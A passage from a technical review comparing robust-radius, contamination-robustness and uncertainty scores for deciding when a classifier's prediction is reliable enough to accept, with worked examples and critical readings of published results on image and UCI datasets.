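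Many of the mistakes were on images of dogs with light fur or a light background. By the fiftieth image, the excess had fallen to a little over twice the implied rate. An unusually small radius can therefore reveal errors that the top probability does not, but the evidence is strongest for the most extreme 1% or so of predictions.

### RAT and the radius as a confidence score

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, made the comparison with top probability that the runtime study lacked, and on larger networks. They estimate the ℓ∞ radius in two ways. Both start from the direction that most quickly increases the network's loss on its own predicted class, with every pixel value moving by the same amount. The first method, RR-BS, doubles the distance along this direction until the class changes and then narrows it down by halving. The second, RR-Fast, evaluates the network at the image and at a distance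 of 0.01, and treats the scores as straight lines between and beyond those points. For each rival class it computes

t = (lead over the rival) / (rate at which the lead shrinks),

and takes the smallest positive t. If a lead of 3 shrinks by 0.6 over the first 0.01, the rate is 60 and the estimate is 3/60 = 0.05. This is the linear formula again, with a slope measured near each image. RR-Fast processed 825 images per second, compared with 952 for the top probability and 18 for a thorough attack called FAB.

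They also designed a training method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), to widen the gap in radius between right and wrong predictions. For images the network classifies correctly, RAT is ordinary adversarial training, which should push right predictions away from the boundary. If the network misclassifies an image, RAT looks for a small change that decreases the loss instead of increasing it, which lets wrong predictions stay close to the boundary. The largest allowed change is 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual attack size for CIFAR-10.

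The next table compares the radius (from RR-BS) with the top probability on the same RAT-trained networks, so differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison. AUROC is again the chance that a wrong prediction is scored as less reliable than a correct one. The middle columns show the share of correct predictions rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of the wrong ones. AURC is the average error rate over all acceptance rates, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. Yan and Weng applied a small tuned change to each image before taking the top probability, which makes it a stronger baseline than the top probability on unchanged images.

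| Dataset and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, top probability | Right rejected, radius | Right rejected, top probability | AURC, radius | AURC, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 95.85% | 93.73% | 13.68% | 33.76% | 1.60 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.80% | 94.12% | 16.59% | 19.90% | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 89.28% | 89.35% | 34.30% | 36.11% | 39.10 | 41.11 |
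| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 86.35% | 86.93% | 43.75% | 44.72% | 67.73 | 69.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.65% | 86.79% | 53.10% | 47.37% | 71.85 | 64.99 |

The radius is clearly better only in the first row, and the 33.76% there has a standard deviation of almost 20 points over three runs. On CIFAR-100, the two scores are nearly level. On ImageNet, the largest and most varied of the datasets, the top probability is better on every measure. At the ImageNet rates, a hospital would refer 53% of the correct predictions to catch 95% of the errors if it used the radius, compared with 47% if it used the top probability.

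In their summary, Yan and Weng claim reductions of up to 29.3% in AURC and 21.62 percentage points in the share of correct predictions rejected. These figures match the change from an ordinary ResNet-110 ranked by top probability to a RAT-trained one ranked by radius, which lowers AURC from 5.09 to 3.60 and the rejected share from 38.21% to 16.59%. Retraining the network but still ranking by top probability lowers them to 3.77 and 19.90%, so most of the improvement comes from the training rather than the radius. Retraining also lowered this network's accuracy from 96.40% to 95.68%.

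Without the special training, the radius has no consistent lead. On an ordinary WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10, ODIN, which rescales the scores before converting them to probabilities and slightly alters the image, had the best AURC (3.48, compared with 4.08 for the radius and 4.43 for the top probability). The radius had the best AUROC (92.61%, compared with 91.32% for ODIN and 89.80% for the top probability).

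It also isn't clear that RAT's separate treatment of correctly and incorrectly classified training images matters much. Ranking by radius gave an AURC of 1.88 (standard deviation 0.48) with plain adversarial training at the same tiny attack size, compared with 1.60 for RAT.

Another experiment fits the findings of Bennette and colleagues. Yan and Weng kept only predictions whose top probability exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, every score became worse at finding errors, but the radius worsened least. They also applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images, and their method still ranked errors better than the other scores.

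### Wrong predictions far from the boundary

A large radius means that the classifier gives the same answer for all nearby inputs, but that answer can be wrong for many of them. Suppose that, across a wide range of similar images, 60% of lesions with any given appearance are benign. The best possible classifier answers "benign" throughout this range. An image in the middle has a large radius and a 40% chance of being misclassified. If an error is considered five times as bad as a referral, Chow's rule would refer all of these images, while a rule based on the radius would accept the ones in the middle.

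A large radius can also be misleading when an input is unlike anything in the training data. In the linear example, multiplying the input (4, 2) by 100 gives (400, 200), which has a score of 1,990 and a radius of 398 instead of 2. If all the training inputs had values between 0 and 5, the classifier has learned nothing about this region, yet its prediction there looks about 200 times as secure. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) rejects distance from a separating plane as a measure of confidence because inputs with large values tend to lie far from any given plane.

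Deep networks can behave in the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there, and from then on the lead of the winning class grows in proportion to the multiplier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that, under a mild condition, the top probability approaches 1 for almost every starting input.

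The radius also grows without limit. Because there are finitely many regions, the lead can shrink no faster than some maximum rate L as the input changes, so the radius is at least the lead divided by L. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It does apply to unbounded inputs such as unscaled laboratory measurements, where a misplaced decimal point could produce a confident prediction with a very large radius.

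*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class to the network whose probability comes to dominate the others far from the training data. A hospital could treat a prediction of that class as a reason to abstain.

Another option is to combine the confidence score with the input's distance from the training data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a simple version on images, adding the distance to each class centre, measured in the network's internal features, to the top probability. The combined score detected errors less well than the top probability alone, and the gap was largest at acceptance rates between 50% and 80%. Most images in that range were confident and correct, and adding the distance mainly shuffled their order. *ShiftGuard* leaves open whether a more refined distance, such as that to the nearest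 training examples, would do better.

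## How far a probabilistic model can be altered before its prediction changes

The robust radius measures how far an input can move before a fixed classifier changes its prediction. But the classifier is also uncertain, because if the hospital had trained it on different patients, its probabilities would have been slightly different and some predictions would have changed. Contamination robustness measures how much the model can change before its prediction for a given input does. Detavernier and De Bock argue that this is easier than estimating epistemic uncertainty, because we can work out how wrong the model could be before its prediction changed without knowing how wrong it actually is.

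### Generative classifiers and contaminated models

The calculation is simplest for a generative classifier, which learns the joint probability p(c, x) of each class c and each combination of features x. A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary image network, estimates only the probability of the class given the features. Suppose a hospital classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign using two features, whether the border is irregular and whether the colour is uneven. A generative classifier estimates how common each of the eight combinations of class and features is among all lesions. For a new lesion with an irregular border and uneven colour, it compares the joint probabilities of "malignant, irregular, uneven" and "benign, irregular, uneven" and predicts the class with the larger one. Dividing both by their sum gives the usual class probabilities and does not change the prediction.

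Contamination, as defined earlier, replaces the learned distribution p with a mixture

p′ = (1 − ε)p + εp\*,

where p\* can be any distribution over classes and features. A prediction is robust at level ε if every such mixture makes the predicted class strictly the most probable. Raising ε only adds mixtures, so a prediction that fails at one level fails at every higher level. Its contamination robustness is the smallest ε at which it fails.

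If the true distribution is one of the mixtures at level ε, and a prediction's robustness exceeds ε, then a classifier that knew the true distribution would predict the same class. The prediction can still be wrong because of aleatoric uncertainty. The first condition is also hard to meet, because a mixture always gives a combination at least 1 − ε times its learned probability. If the model gives any probability to a combination that never occurs in reality, the true distribution is not among the mixtures for any ε below 1. Robustness is therefore more useful in practice for ranking predictions than as a guarantee about any one of them.

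### Credal classifiers

These ideas come from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which works with sets of distributions instead of single ones. A credal classifier takes such a set and returns every class that is most probable under at least one distribution in the set. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014) illustrates this with two distributions over four classes.

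| Class | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The credal classifier returns a and b under this criterion, which is called E-admissibility. Many credal classifiers instead use maximality, which removes a class only if some other class is more probable under every distribution. Maximality would keep c as well here, because a only ties with c under the second distribution and b only ties with c under the first. Detavernier and De Bock note that the choice doesn't affect robustness, because whenever one criterion leaves a single class, so does the other.

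An ordinary prediction is robust to a set of distributions exactly when the credal classifier returns that class alone. This already gives the hospital an abstention rule, which is to issue the prediction if the credal classifier returns one class and refer the patient if it returns several. Detavernier and De Bock trace their approach to Corani and Zaffalon's 2008 observation that ordinary classifiers tend to do worse on cases where their credal counterparts return several classes. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) makes the same comparison for a classifier that reads the segments of noisy digits. More noise quickly lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy, while the credal version limited the loss by returning more than one answer for some segments.

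However, someone has to choose the set, and the hospital would refer almost nobody if it were very small and almost everybody if it were very large. Contamination robustness avoids fixing the set in advance. It starts with only the learned distribution, enlarges the set until a second class appears, and records its size at that point. The hospital still needs a threshold on that size, which it can set as it would for any other score.

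### Contaminating the joint distribution

For the global measure, the contamination applies to the whole joint distribution. Let p₁ be the joint probability of the predicted class with the observed features, and p₂ that of the runner-up. The mixture that most favours the runner-up puts all of p\*'s probability on the runner-up class with the observed features. Checking this mixture is enough because, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, every contaminated distribution is an average of mixtures whose p\* sits on a single outcome.

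Under this worst mixture, the predicted class has probability (1 − ε)p₁ and the runner-up has (1 − ε)p₂ + ε. The prediction stops being robust when they are equal:

(1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁.

Writing Δ for the gap p₁ − p₂, this becomes ε = (1 − ε)Δ, and so

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

The gap Δ is at most 1, so global robustness never exceeds one half. Global robustness increases with Δ, so ranking predictions by either gives the same order. The next table applies the formula to two inputs of a two-class model.

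| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability, predicted class | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Joint probability, other class | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Probability of the features | 0.08 | 0.0065 |
| Top class probability | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Gap Δ | 0.04 | 0.0055 |
| Global robustness | 0.038 | 0.0055 |

A rule based on the top probability would refer A first, and a rule based on global robustness would refer B first. The orders differ because Δ is the probability of the features multiplied by the lead of the top class probability over the next. B has the larger lead (0.85 against 0.5), but its features are about twelve times rarer.

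If the model's probabilities are exact, A should be referred first, because A has a 25% chance of error and B only 8%. The right order is less clear if the probabilities are estimated. Among 1,000 training patients, about 80 would share A's features, with about 60 of them in the predicted class. Only six or seven would share B's features, and the estimate for B's other class would be based on one patient or none. A few different patients in the training set could change B's prediction but would be unlikely to change A's. The global measure therefore lowers the score of unusual inputs, whereas a robust radius can grow without limit far from the training data.

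The penalty for rarity becomes a problem when there are many features. With 20 two-valued features there are about a million combinations, so most inputs have a tiny joint probability and a tiny Δ, even when their class is clear. With continuous features, any exact combination has probability zero, and the slightest contamination can overturn every prediction.

The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. In a 2025 seminar talk, De Bock considered a distance based on the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When at least one feature is continuous, the resulting robustness depends only on the ratio of the two largest class probabilities. With two classes, this robustness ranks predictions in the same order as the top class probability. Its advantage is that a discriminative classifier can supply the ratio, since the probability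 of the features cancels out. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) develops distance-based measures of this kind.

### Contaminating each part of a naive Bayes classifier

Many models build their joint distribution from smaller ones. The local measure contaminates each of these separately, but it has to change them all at once, because checking one parameter at a time can miss a weakness. De Bock and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no variables and three parameters. The first variable is "yes" with probability 0.45, and the second is "yes" with probability 0.2 if the first is and 0.9 if it isn't. The most probable outcome is "no, yes", at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, followed by "yes, no" at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Changing any one or two parameters by 0.06 doesn't change the most probable outcome. Changing all three by 0.06 can give "yes, no" a probability of 0.51 × 0.86 =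 0.439 and "no, yes" only 0.49 × 0.84 = 0.412. The two outcomes become equally probable when each parameter moves by 0.05.

(De Bock and colleagues call this a "global" analysis because it varies all the parameters together. In the terminology of Detavernier and De Bock it is local, because each parameter distribution has its own contamination.)

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each feature given that class:

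p(c, x) = p(c) · p(x₁|c) · … · p(x_N|c).

Let ĉ be the predicted class and c a rival. The worst contamination of the class distribution puts all of its weight ε on c. For each feature, the worst case under c puts ε on the observed value, and the worst case under ĉ puts it on some other value. These are separate distributions, so all the worst cases can occur together. Every factor for ĉ shrinks to 1 − ε times its old value, and every factor for c becomes 1 − ε times its old value plus ε. Setting the two products equal and dividing both sides by (1 − ε) once for each factor gives

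(p(c) + t)(p(x₁|c) + t) … (p(x_N|c) + t) = p(ĉ, x), where t = ε/(1 − ε).

The left side grows with ε and the right side is fixed, so there is exactly one solution. At ε = 0.5, t equals 1 and the left side is at least 1, so the solution lies between 0 and 0.5. With several rivals, the local robustness is the smallest of their solutions.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features, each with probability 0.8 under the predicted class and 0.2 under the rival. The equation is then (0.5 + t)(0.2 + t)² = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Bisection, the repeated halving Liu and colleagues used to find robust radii, solves it as follows.

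| ε tried | t | Left side | Robust at this ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.237 | Yes, so try higher |
| 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.704 | No, so try lower |
| 0.3125 | 0.455 | 0.409 | No, so try lower |
| 0.28125 | 0.391 | 0.312 | Yes, so try higher |
| 0.296875 | 0.422 | 0.357 | No, so try lower |

After ten steps the interval runs from 0.2842 to 0.2847, so the local robustness is about 0.284. The global robustness of the same prediction is 0.30/1.30, or about 0.231.

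The local measure also gives lower scores to predictions based on rare feature values. With one feature and two equally common classes, if the observed value has probability 0.8 under one class and 0.2 under the other, the predicted class has a posterior probability of 0.80 and the local robustness is 0.231. If those probabilities are instead 0.01 and 0.001, the posterior rises to 0.91 but the robustness falls to 0.0087. Adding about 0.01 to the second probability would change the prediction, and estimates from a few hundred training cases can easily be off by that much.

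Adding features affects the two measures differently. With ten features of the kind in the bisection example instead of two, local robustness rises from 0.284 to 0.352, while global robustness falls from 0.231 to 0.051 because each combination of feature values is rarer. The rise in local robustness is justified if the ten features are independent pieces of evidence. If they are near copies of one another, they add hardly any evidence, but local robustness still rises because every contaminated model in the local set is a naive Bayes model. The local set therefore doesn't cover errors in the independence assumption, whereas the global set allows contaminating distributions of any form.

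Contamination is one of three ways of varying the parts that Detavernier and De Bock worked out in 2026. The other two place limits on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and on the chi-squared divergence, which squares each difference and divides it by the original probability. Let q be the learned probability of a feature value and δ the permitted size of the change. The upper limits (never above 1) are

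- (1 − δ)q + δ for contamination,
- q + δ for total variation,
- q + √(δq(1 − q)) for chi-squared divergence.

At δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.109 under contamination and 0.11 under total variation, but only to 0.041 under chi-squared divergence. A probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.82, 0.90 and 0.93 respectively. The chi-squared version is therefore more lenient than the other two towards predictions that depend on rare feature values. The choice among them has to rest on how well each one separates right predictions from wrong ones, because the definitions don't determine which is best.

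### Evidence from 2014 to 2020

De Bock and colleagues tested naive Bayes classifiers on 18 public datasets, with subjects ranging from credit applications to handwritten digits. They split each continuous feature at its median and ran ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which gave 50 trained classifiers per dataset. They then grouped the test cases by local robustness in steps of 0.01 and plotted the accuracy of each group. The more robust groups clearly tended to be more accurate.

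The other experiment predicted which of 23 facial muscle movements, such as raising the cheeks or parting the lips, were present in photographs of posed faces. The dataset had 589 faces, two thirds of them used for training. A separate classifier made a first guess for each movement, and a graphical model combined the guesses with information about which movements tend to occur together. This raised the share of correct labels from about 87% to 89%. Here, robustness was measured for all 23 labels together. Median robustness fell steadily as the number of wrong labels rose from zero to four, so it gave some indication of how wrong a prediction was.

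Neither experiment compared robustness with the top probability. Confident predictions tend to be robust, so robustness could correlate with accuracy without giving the hospital any information beyond the ordinary probabilities.

*Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) did include such a comparison. A sum-product network builds a joint distribution out of simple ones by repeatedly taking products and weighted averages. The local measure contaminates the weights of every average. Checking a prediction's robustness is computationally hard for these networks in general, but Mauá and colleagues proved that it takes polynomial time when there is a single class variable and no internal node has more than one parent.

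The networks were trained on small images of handwritten digits, 70 for each digit, which were repeatedly split at random into training and test halves. The networks were 99.31% accurate. The table compares robustness with the lead of the most probable class over the second most probable.

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Median robustness | 0.0363 | 0.0029 |
| Mean robustness | 0.0369 | 0.0043 |
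| Highest robustness | 0.1524 | 0.0199 |
| Median lead | 0.0909 | 0.0880 |
| Mean lead | 0.0976 | 0.1042 |
| Highest lead | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |

The median robustness of the correct predictions was more than twelve times that of the wrong ones, while their median leads were almost equal. More than half of the correct predictions had a robustness above 0.0199, but none of the wrong ones did. A threshold of 0.02 would have accepted about half the images or more with no errors, but because it was chosen after seeing these results, it should be expected to do somewhat worse on new images.

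However, there were few wrong predictions. Half of the 700 images is 350, so an accuracy of 99.31% means two or three errors per split, and repeated splits draw on the same images. The probabilities are also a weak baseline. If the lead never exceeds one third, the top probability never exceeds two thirds, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. The advantage of robustness might have been smaller for a model with better probabilities.

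*Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data* (de Wit, de Campos and colleagues, 2019) later extended the measure to data with both numerical and categorical features and applied it to online purchases, some of them fraudulent. *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* (Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos, 2018) arranged several classifiers in sequence and passed a case to the next one when the measure showed the current prediction to be unreliable. This is a form of abstention in which the case goes to another classifier instead of a person.

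In *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests*, Correia, Peharz and de Campos (2020) moved from sum-product networks to random forests, which classify by averaging many decision trees. A generative forest turns each tree into a joint distribution. If 20 of 100 training cases go right at a fork and 80 go left, the branches get weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and each leaf has its own distribution for the cases that end there. At ε = 0.1, contamination can move the weight of 0.2 to anything between 0.18 and 0.28. Correia and colleagues contaminated the weights at every fork of every tree at once, along with the leaf distributions, and found each prediction's robustness by binary search.

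They trained forests of 30 trees on 70% of each of 12 public datasets and tested them on the rest. For a series of robustness thresholds, they compared the accuracy of predictions above and below the threshold, wherever at least 30 test cases were available. More robust predictions were more likely to be correct. As in the 2014 study, they plotted curves only for robustness on these datasets and did not compare it with another score.

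On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the least robust images often had irregular shapes, and the forest misclassified them more often. But Correia and colleagues warn that the local measure doesn't reliably identify unusual inputs. A misshapen digit can have a low probability under the model and still get a robust prediction, which they think nobody should trust. The opposite case is a 9 with an incomplete loop, which is fairly common in handwriting but hard to tell from a 4. They suggest withholding a prediction for the ambiguous 9, but collecting more data and perhaps retraining when inputs are unfamiliar.

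To detect unfamiliar inputs, they used the probability of the features, p(x), which a generative model provides without extra computation. In one test, they trained forests on either red or white wines and then tried to recognise wines of the other colour. Using low p(x) to identify these wines gave an AUROC of 0.98 in both directions. Using the top probability of an ordinary random forest gave 0.49 in one direction, no better than chance, and 0.78 in the other. The global measure already includes p(x) as a factor in Δ, but a low value of that measure could mean either that the input is ambiguous or that it is merely rare.

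### Small training sets and distribution shift

If contamination robustness responds to errors in the learned model, it should help most when the training set is small or comes from a different distribution. Detavernier and De Bock tested this in 2025 with artificial data, which let them control both conditions. The task had three classes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in the structured part of the data, and four features with two, three, three and four possible values.

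The test distribution was a mixture of two parts. In the structured part, which had a weight of 0.7, the features were independent given the class, and each feature took one particular value with probability 0.85. The other part was a distribution with random probabilities, which breaks the independence assumption of naive Bayes and makes the task harder. The 1,000 test cases came from this mixture, which stayed the same throughout.

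Detavernier and De Bock drew the training data from a mixture of the test distribution and another random distribution, whose weight was 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A higher weight allowed a larger shift. Training sets had 25, 50 or 100 cases. For each of the nine combinations of weight and size, they generated ten training distributions and drew ten training sets from each, which gave 900 naive Bayes classifiers. With no shift, a training set of 25 cases contains only about six or seven examples of the rarest class, so the classifier's estimates for that class are very rough.

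Detavernier and De Bock then ranked each classifier's predictions by seven scores. Two were the global and local robustness. Another two were one minus the classifier's top class probability and the entropy of its class probabilities. The last three used ten further classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the training set. They used the average entropy of the ten as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy of their averaged probabilities as the measure of total uncertainty, and the difference between the two as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. For every score, Detavernier and De Bock plotted selective accuracy against the acceptance rate and averaged the curves over the 100 training sets of each combination.

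The robustness scores were competitive with all five uncertainty scores when the training sets were larger and there was no shift. As the training sets became smaller, the curves of the uncertainty scores fell, while those of the robustness scores stayed relatively high. Shift widened the gap, especially with small training sets. The robustness scores lost much accuracy only in the hardest setting, with 25 training cases and the largest shift. They also varied considerably less between training sets, which matters to a hospital that will train its classifier only once. With small training sets, local robustness did slightly better when there was no shift, and global robustness did better when there was.

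Detavernier and De Bock published these results as curves, without numerical areas or accuracies, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The design may also favour robustness. The structured part puts 0.85⁴, or 52%, of each class on a single combination of feature values, while the random part is spread over all 72 combinations. Rare combinations therefore come disproportionately from the random part, where naive Bayes has little to learn from. A score that is lower for rare inputs will do well on such data, but it could do worse where rare inputs are easy to classify, as with an uncommon disease that has unmistakable symptoms. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock later found no clear winner between robustness and uncertainty scores on public datasets.

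## Robustness compared with uncertainty measures on public datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock compared robustness and uncertainty scores on 14 public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a collection that researchers often use to test classifiers. The datasets cover subjects such as credit applications, heart scans and students' grades. On each dataset, they trained a naive Bayes classifier and a generative forest, then ranked the test predictions by global robustness, local robustness and six uncertainty scores.

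Five of the six uncertainty scores were also used in the experiments on artificial data. Two of these, the entropy and one minus the top probability, use the classifier's own class probabilities. The other three use ten retrained classifiers. Total uncertainty is the entropy (in bits) of their averaged probabilities, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty. The sixth score is the margin, the gap between the top two classes, and a small margin means high uncertainty.

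If five of the ten classifiers give "malignant" a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1, the total uncertainty is 1, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 is epistemic. If all ten give 0.5, the total is again 1, but all of it is aleatoric.

Most of the 14 datasets have two classes. With two classes, the entropy and the margin depend only on the top probability, so all three measures rank predictions in the same order.

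### Results on 14 datasets

The next table averages the published areas under the accuracy-rejection curve over the 14 datasets. For the last row, Detavernier and De Bock trained the naive Bayes classifier on only 50 cases, after changing each feature value to a different one with probability 0.2. They did not alter the test cases, so the training and test distributions differed.

| Classifier and training data | Top probability | Total uncertainty | Local robustness | Global robustness | Datasets where local robustness is best |
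|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full training set | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 6 of 14 |
| Generative forest, full training set | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.896 | 0.861 | 7 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 noisy cases | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 9 of 14 |

In the first row, local robustness has the best score on six datasets, more than any other measure, but its average is lower than those of total uncertainty and top probability. It beats the best uncertainty score by at most 0.007 on those six datasets and trails it by 0.03 or more on four of the other eight. Counting wins also overstates its advantage, because the uncertainty scores' eight wins are split among six measures.

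The evidence for robustness is stronger for the forests. Local robustness beats the best uncertainty score by more than 0.024 on three datasets and never trails it by more than about 0.015. Its average is also higher than the 0.886 of epistemic uncertainty, the best of the six uncertainty scores for forests.

With 50 noisy training cases, local robustness overtakes total uncertainty on average, as the experiments on artificial data would suggest. Detavernier and De Bock also tried 100 and 200 cases and noise levels of 0 and 0.1. They show all nine combinations for one dataset, which records students' results in Portuguese. There, the gap between robustness and uncertainty grew more as noise increased than as the training set shrank.

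The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table below shows results for seven of them, using the full training sets. "Best uncertainty" is the highest of the six uncertainty scores. It is a demanding standard because picking the highest score requires the test labels.

| Dataset | Naive Bayes: best uncertainty | Naive Bayes: local | Naive Bayes: global | Forest: best uncertainty | Forest: local | Forest: global |
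|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.920 | 0.889 | 0.747 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.786 |
| Australian Credit | 0.923 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| German Credit | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.830 |
| SPECT Heart | 0.951 | 0.892 | 0.574 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.900 |
| Student Performance, mathematics | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.962 | 0.932 |
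| Student Performance, Portuguese | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.923 |

For the naive Bayes classifier, local robustness performs almost no better than the uncertainty measures on the breast cancer data and considerably worse on the heart scans.

### The failure of global robustness on SPECT Heart

Global robustness scores 0.574 on SPECT Heart with naive Bayes, which is worse than ranking the predictions at random. The classifier must have been right on at least 70% of the test cases, because otherwise even a perfect ranking could not reach the 0.951 that another measure scores. The expected area for a random ranking equals the accuracy, so a random ranking would score at least 0.70 on average.

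The likely cause is a combination of rare feature values and unbalanced classes. Each case in SPECT Heart has 22 yes-or-no features, which are partial diagnoses for different parts of a heart scan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository supplies a fixed split into 80 training and 187 test cases. According to the description on Hugging Face, 55 cases are normal and 212 are abnormal overall. The training set has 40 of each, so the test set has 15 normal and 172 abnormal cases.

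With so many features, global robustness depends mostly on how common the exact combination of feature values is. Normal hearts probably resemble one another, with no defect in most places, while abnormal hearts can have defects in many different places. If each feature is clear with probability 0.9 in a normal heart and 0.6 in an abnormal one, and the two classes are equally common, a scan that is clear everywhere has a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.9²² = 0.049 with "normal". A scan with defects in 11 places has a joint probability of 0.00000008 with "abnormal". The classifier gives both predictions a probability above 99.9%, but the gap Δ is more than 600,000 times larger for the first, so global robustness would place nearly all the "normal" predictions at the top of the ranking.

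On this test set, most "normal" predictions are wrong. An area as low as 0.574 requires at least 28 errors on the 187 cases. Only 15 of the scans are normal, so at least 13 of those errors are abnormal scans labelled "normal". Each normal scan the classifier gets right raises that minimum by one, so at most about 35% of its "normal" predictions can be right. A ranking that rejects these predictions last will lose accuracy as it rejects more cases.

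The balanced training set makes this worse. A classifier whose probabilities are exact when the classes are equally common may give a scan a 0.9 probability of being normal, but the correct probability is only 0.44 when abnormal scans outnumber normal ones by 172 to 15. Robustness doesn't help with this distribution shift, though it is meant to help with shift, because the most common combinations of features become the least reliable.

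### Combining robustness and uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain but robust, or the reverse, so the two kinds of score might find different errors. Detavernier and De Bock combined them by averaging positions in the two rankings. If a prediction has position n_u by uncertainty and n_r by robustness, counting from the least reliable, its combined position is

h = γn_u + (1 − γ)n_r.

The weight γ ranges from 0, which orders predictions by robustness alone, to 1, which orders them by uncertainty alone. With γ = 0.75, a prediction ranked 10th by uncertainty and 40th by robustness has h = 17.5, and one ranked 20th and 12th has h = 18, so the combined rule rejects the first prediction earlier.

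To choose γ, they computed the area on the training set for a range of values and took the best one. Because this choice may overfit the training data, they then moved γ part of the way toward 0 or 1. They chose the size of this adjustment by five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly holding out a fifth of the training set and checking which adjustment worked best there.

For naive Bayes, they combined aleatoric uncertainty with each robustness measure. The table shows how often the combination had a larger area than both of its parts, and how often it only equalled the better of the two.

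| Combination | Better than both parts | Equal to the better part | Worse than the better part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes: aleatoric uncertainty and local robustness | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes: aleatoric uncertainty and global robustness | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Forest: total uncertainty and local robustness | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Detavernier and De Bock say that the combination wins in most cases, but their count includes ties. The combination does work well with global robustness, which is surprising because that measure does poorly alone. Global robustness accounts for how rare the features are, so it may add information that the class probabilities lack. But the gains are small. The largest is 0.0145, on a survey of older people where every score has an area near 0.5. On six of the 14 datasets, local robustness alone has a larger area than the combination with global robustness.

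With forests, the weight for local robustness was exactly 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, so the method used one score alone instead of combining two. On three of them it used the worse score. On Lymphography, a small medical dataset, it used robustness alone and got an area of 0.898, while total uncertainty alone would have given 0.909. Detavernier and De Bock later found from the test labels that the best weight there was 0.67. They read the extreme weights as a possible sign of overfitting. A forest usually makes few errors on the cases it was trained on, so a few errors could decide the weight. A hospital would do better to choose γ on labelled cases kept out of training, although this would leave fewer cases to train on.

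### How strong the evidence is

For the full training sets, Detavernier and De Bock describe one random split per dataset, with 40% of the cases held out for testing. The tables give no error bars or significance tests. The areas are sensitive to single cases. One solar flare dataset has 323 cases, about 129 of them for testing. Ranking one wrong prediction last instead of first lowers the area there by 0.042, which is more than any lead that local robustness has over the best uncertainty score in the three settings.

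The results were different in an earlier version of the study, *Robustness and uncertainty* (December 2025), which used the same 14 datasets but only naive Bayes and no margin score. It reported "no clear winner" between the two approaches. By its figures, local robustness was best on four datasets, global robustness on one and an uncertainty score on nine. The March version calls local robustness the best measure "in most cases", although neither six nor seven of 14 datasets is a majority.

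Many of the areas changed between the two versions. On Breast Cancer Wisconsin, entropy led local robustness 0.9968 to 0.9962 in December but trailed it 0.9906 to 0.9971 in March. On Heart Disease, the area for entropy rose from 0.760 to 0.871. Different random splits probably explain part of this, and changes in data preparation may explain some too. Either way, a lead of 0.007 on one split is weak evidence.

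With naive Bayes and the full training sets, local robustness beats total uncertainty on six of the 14 datasets, loses on seven and ties on one. With 50 noisy cases it wins on 10, but if the two scores were equally good, one of them would still win on at least 10 datasets about 18% of the time. The clearest result is for forests, where local robustness beats the top probability on 12 datasets. A result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Even this figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the datasets include two closely related pairs, on solar flares and on student performance.

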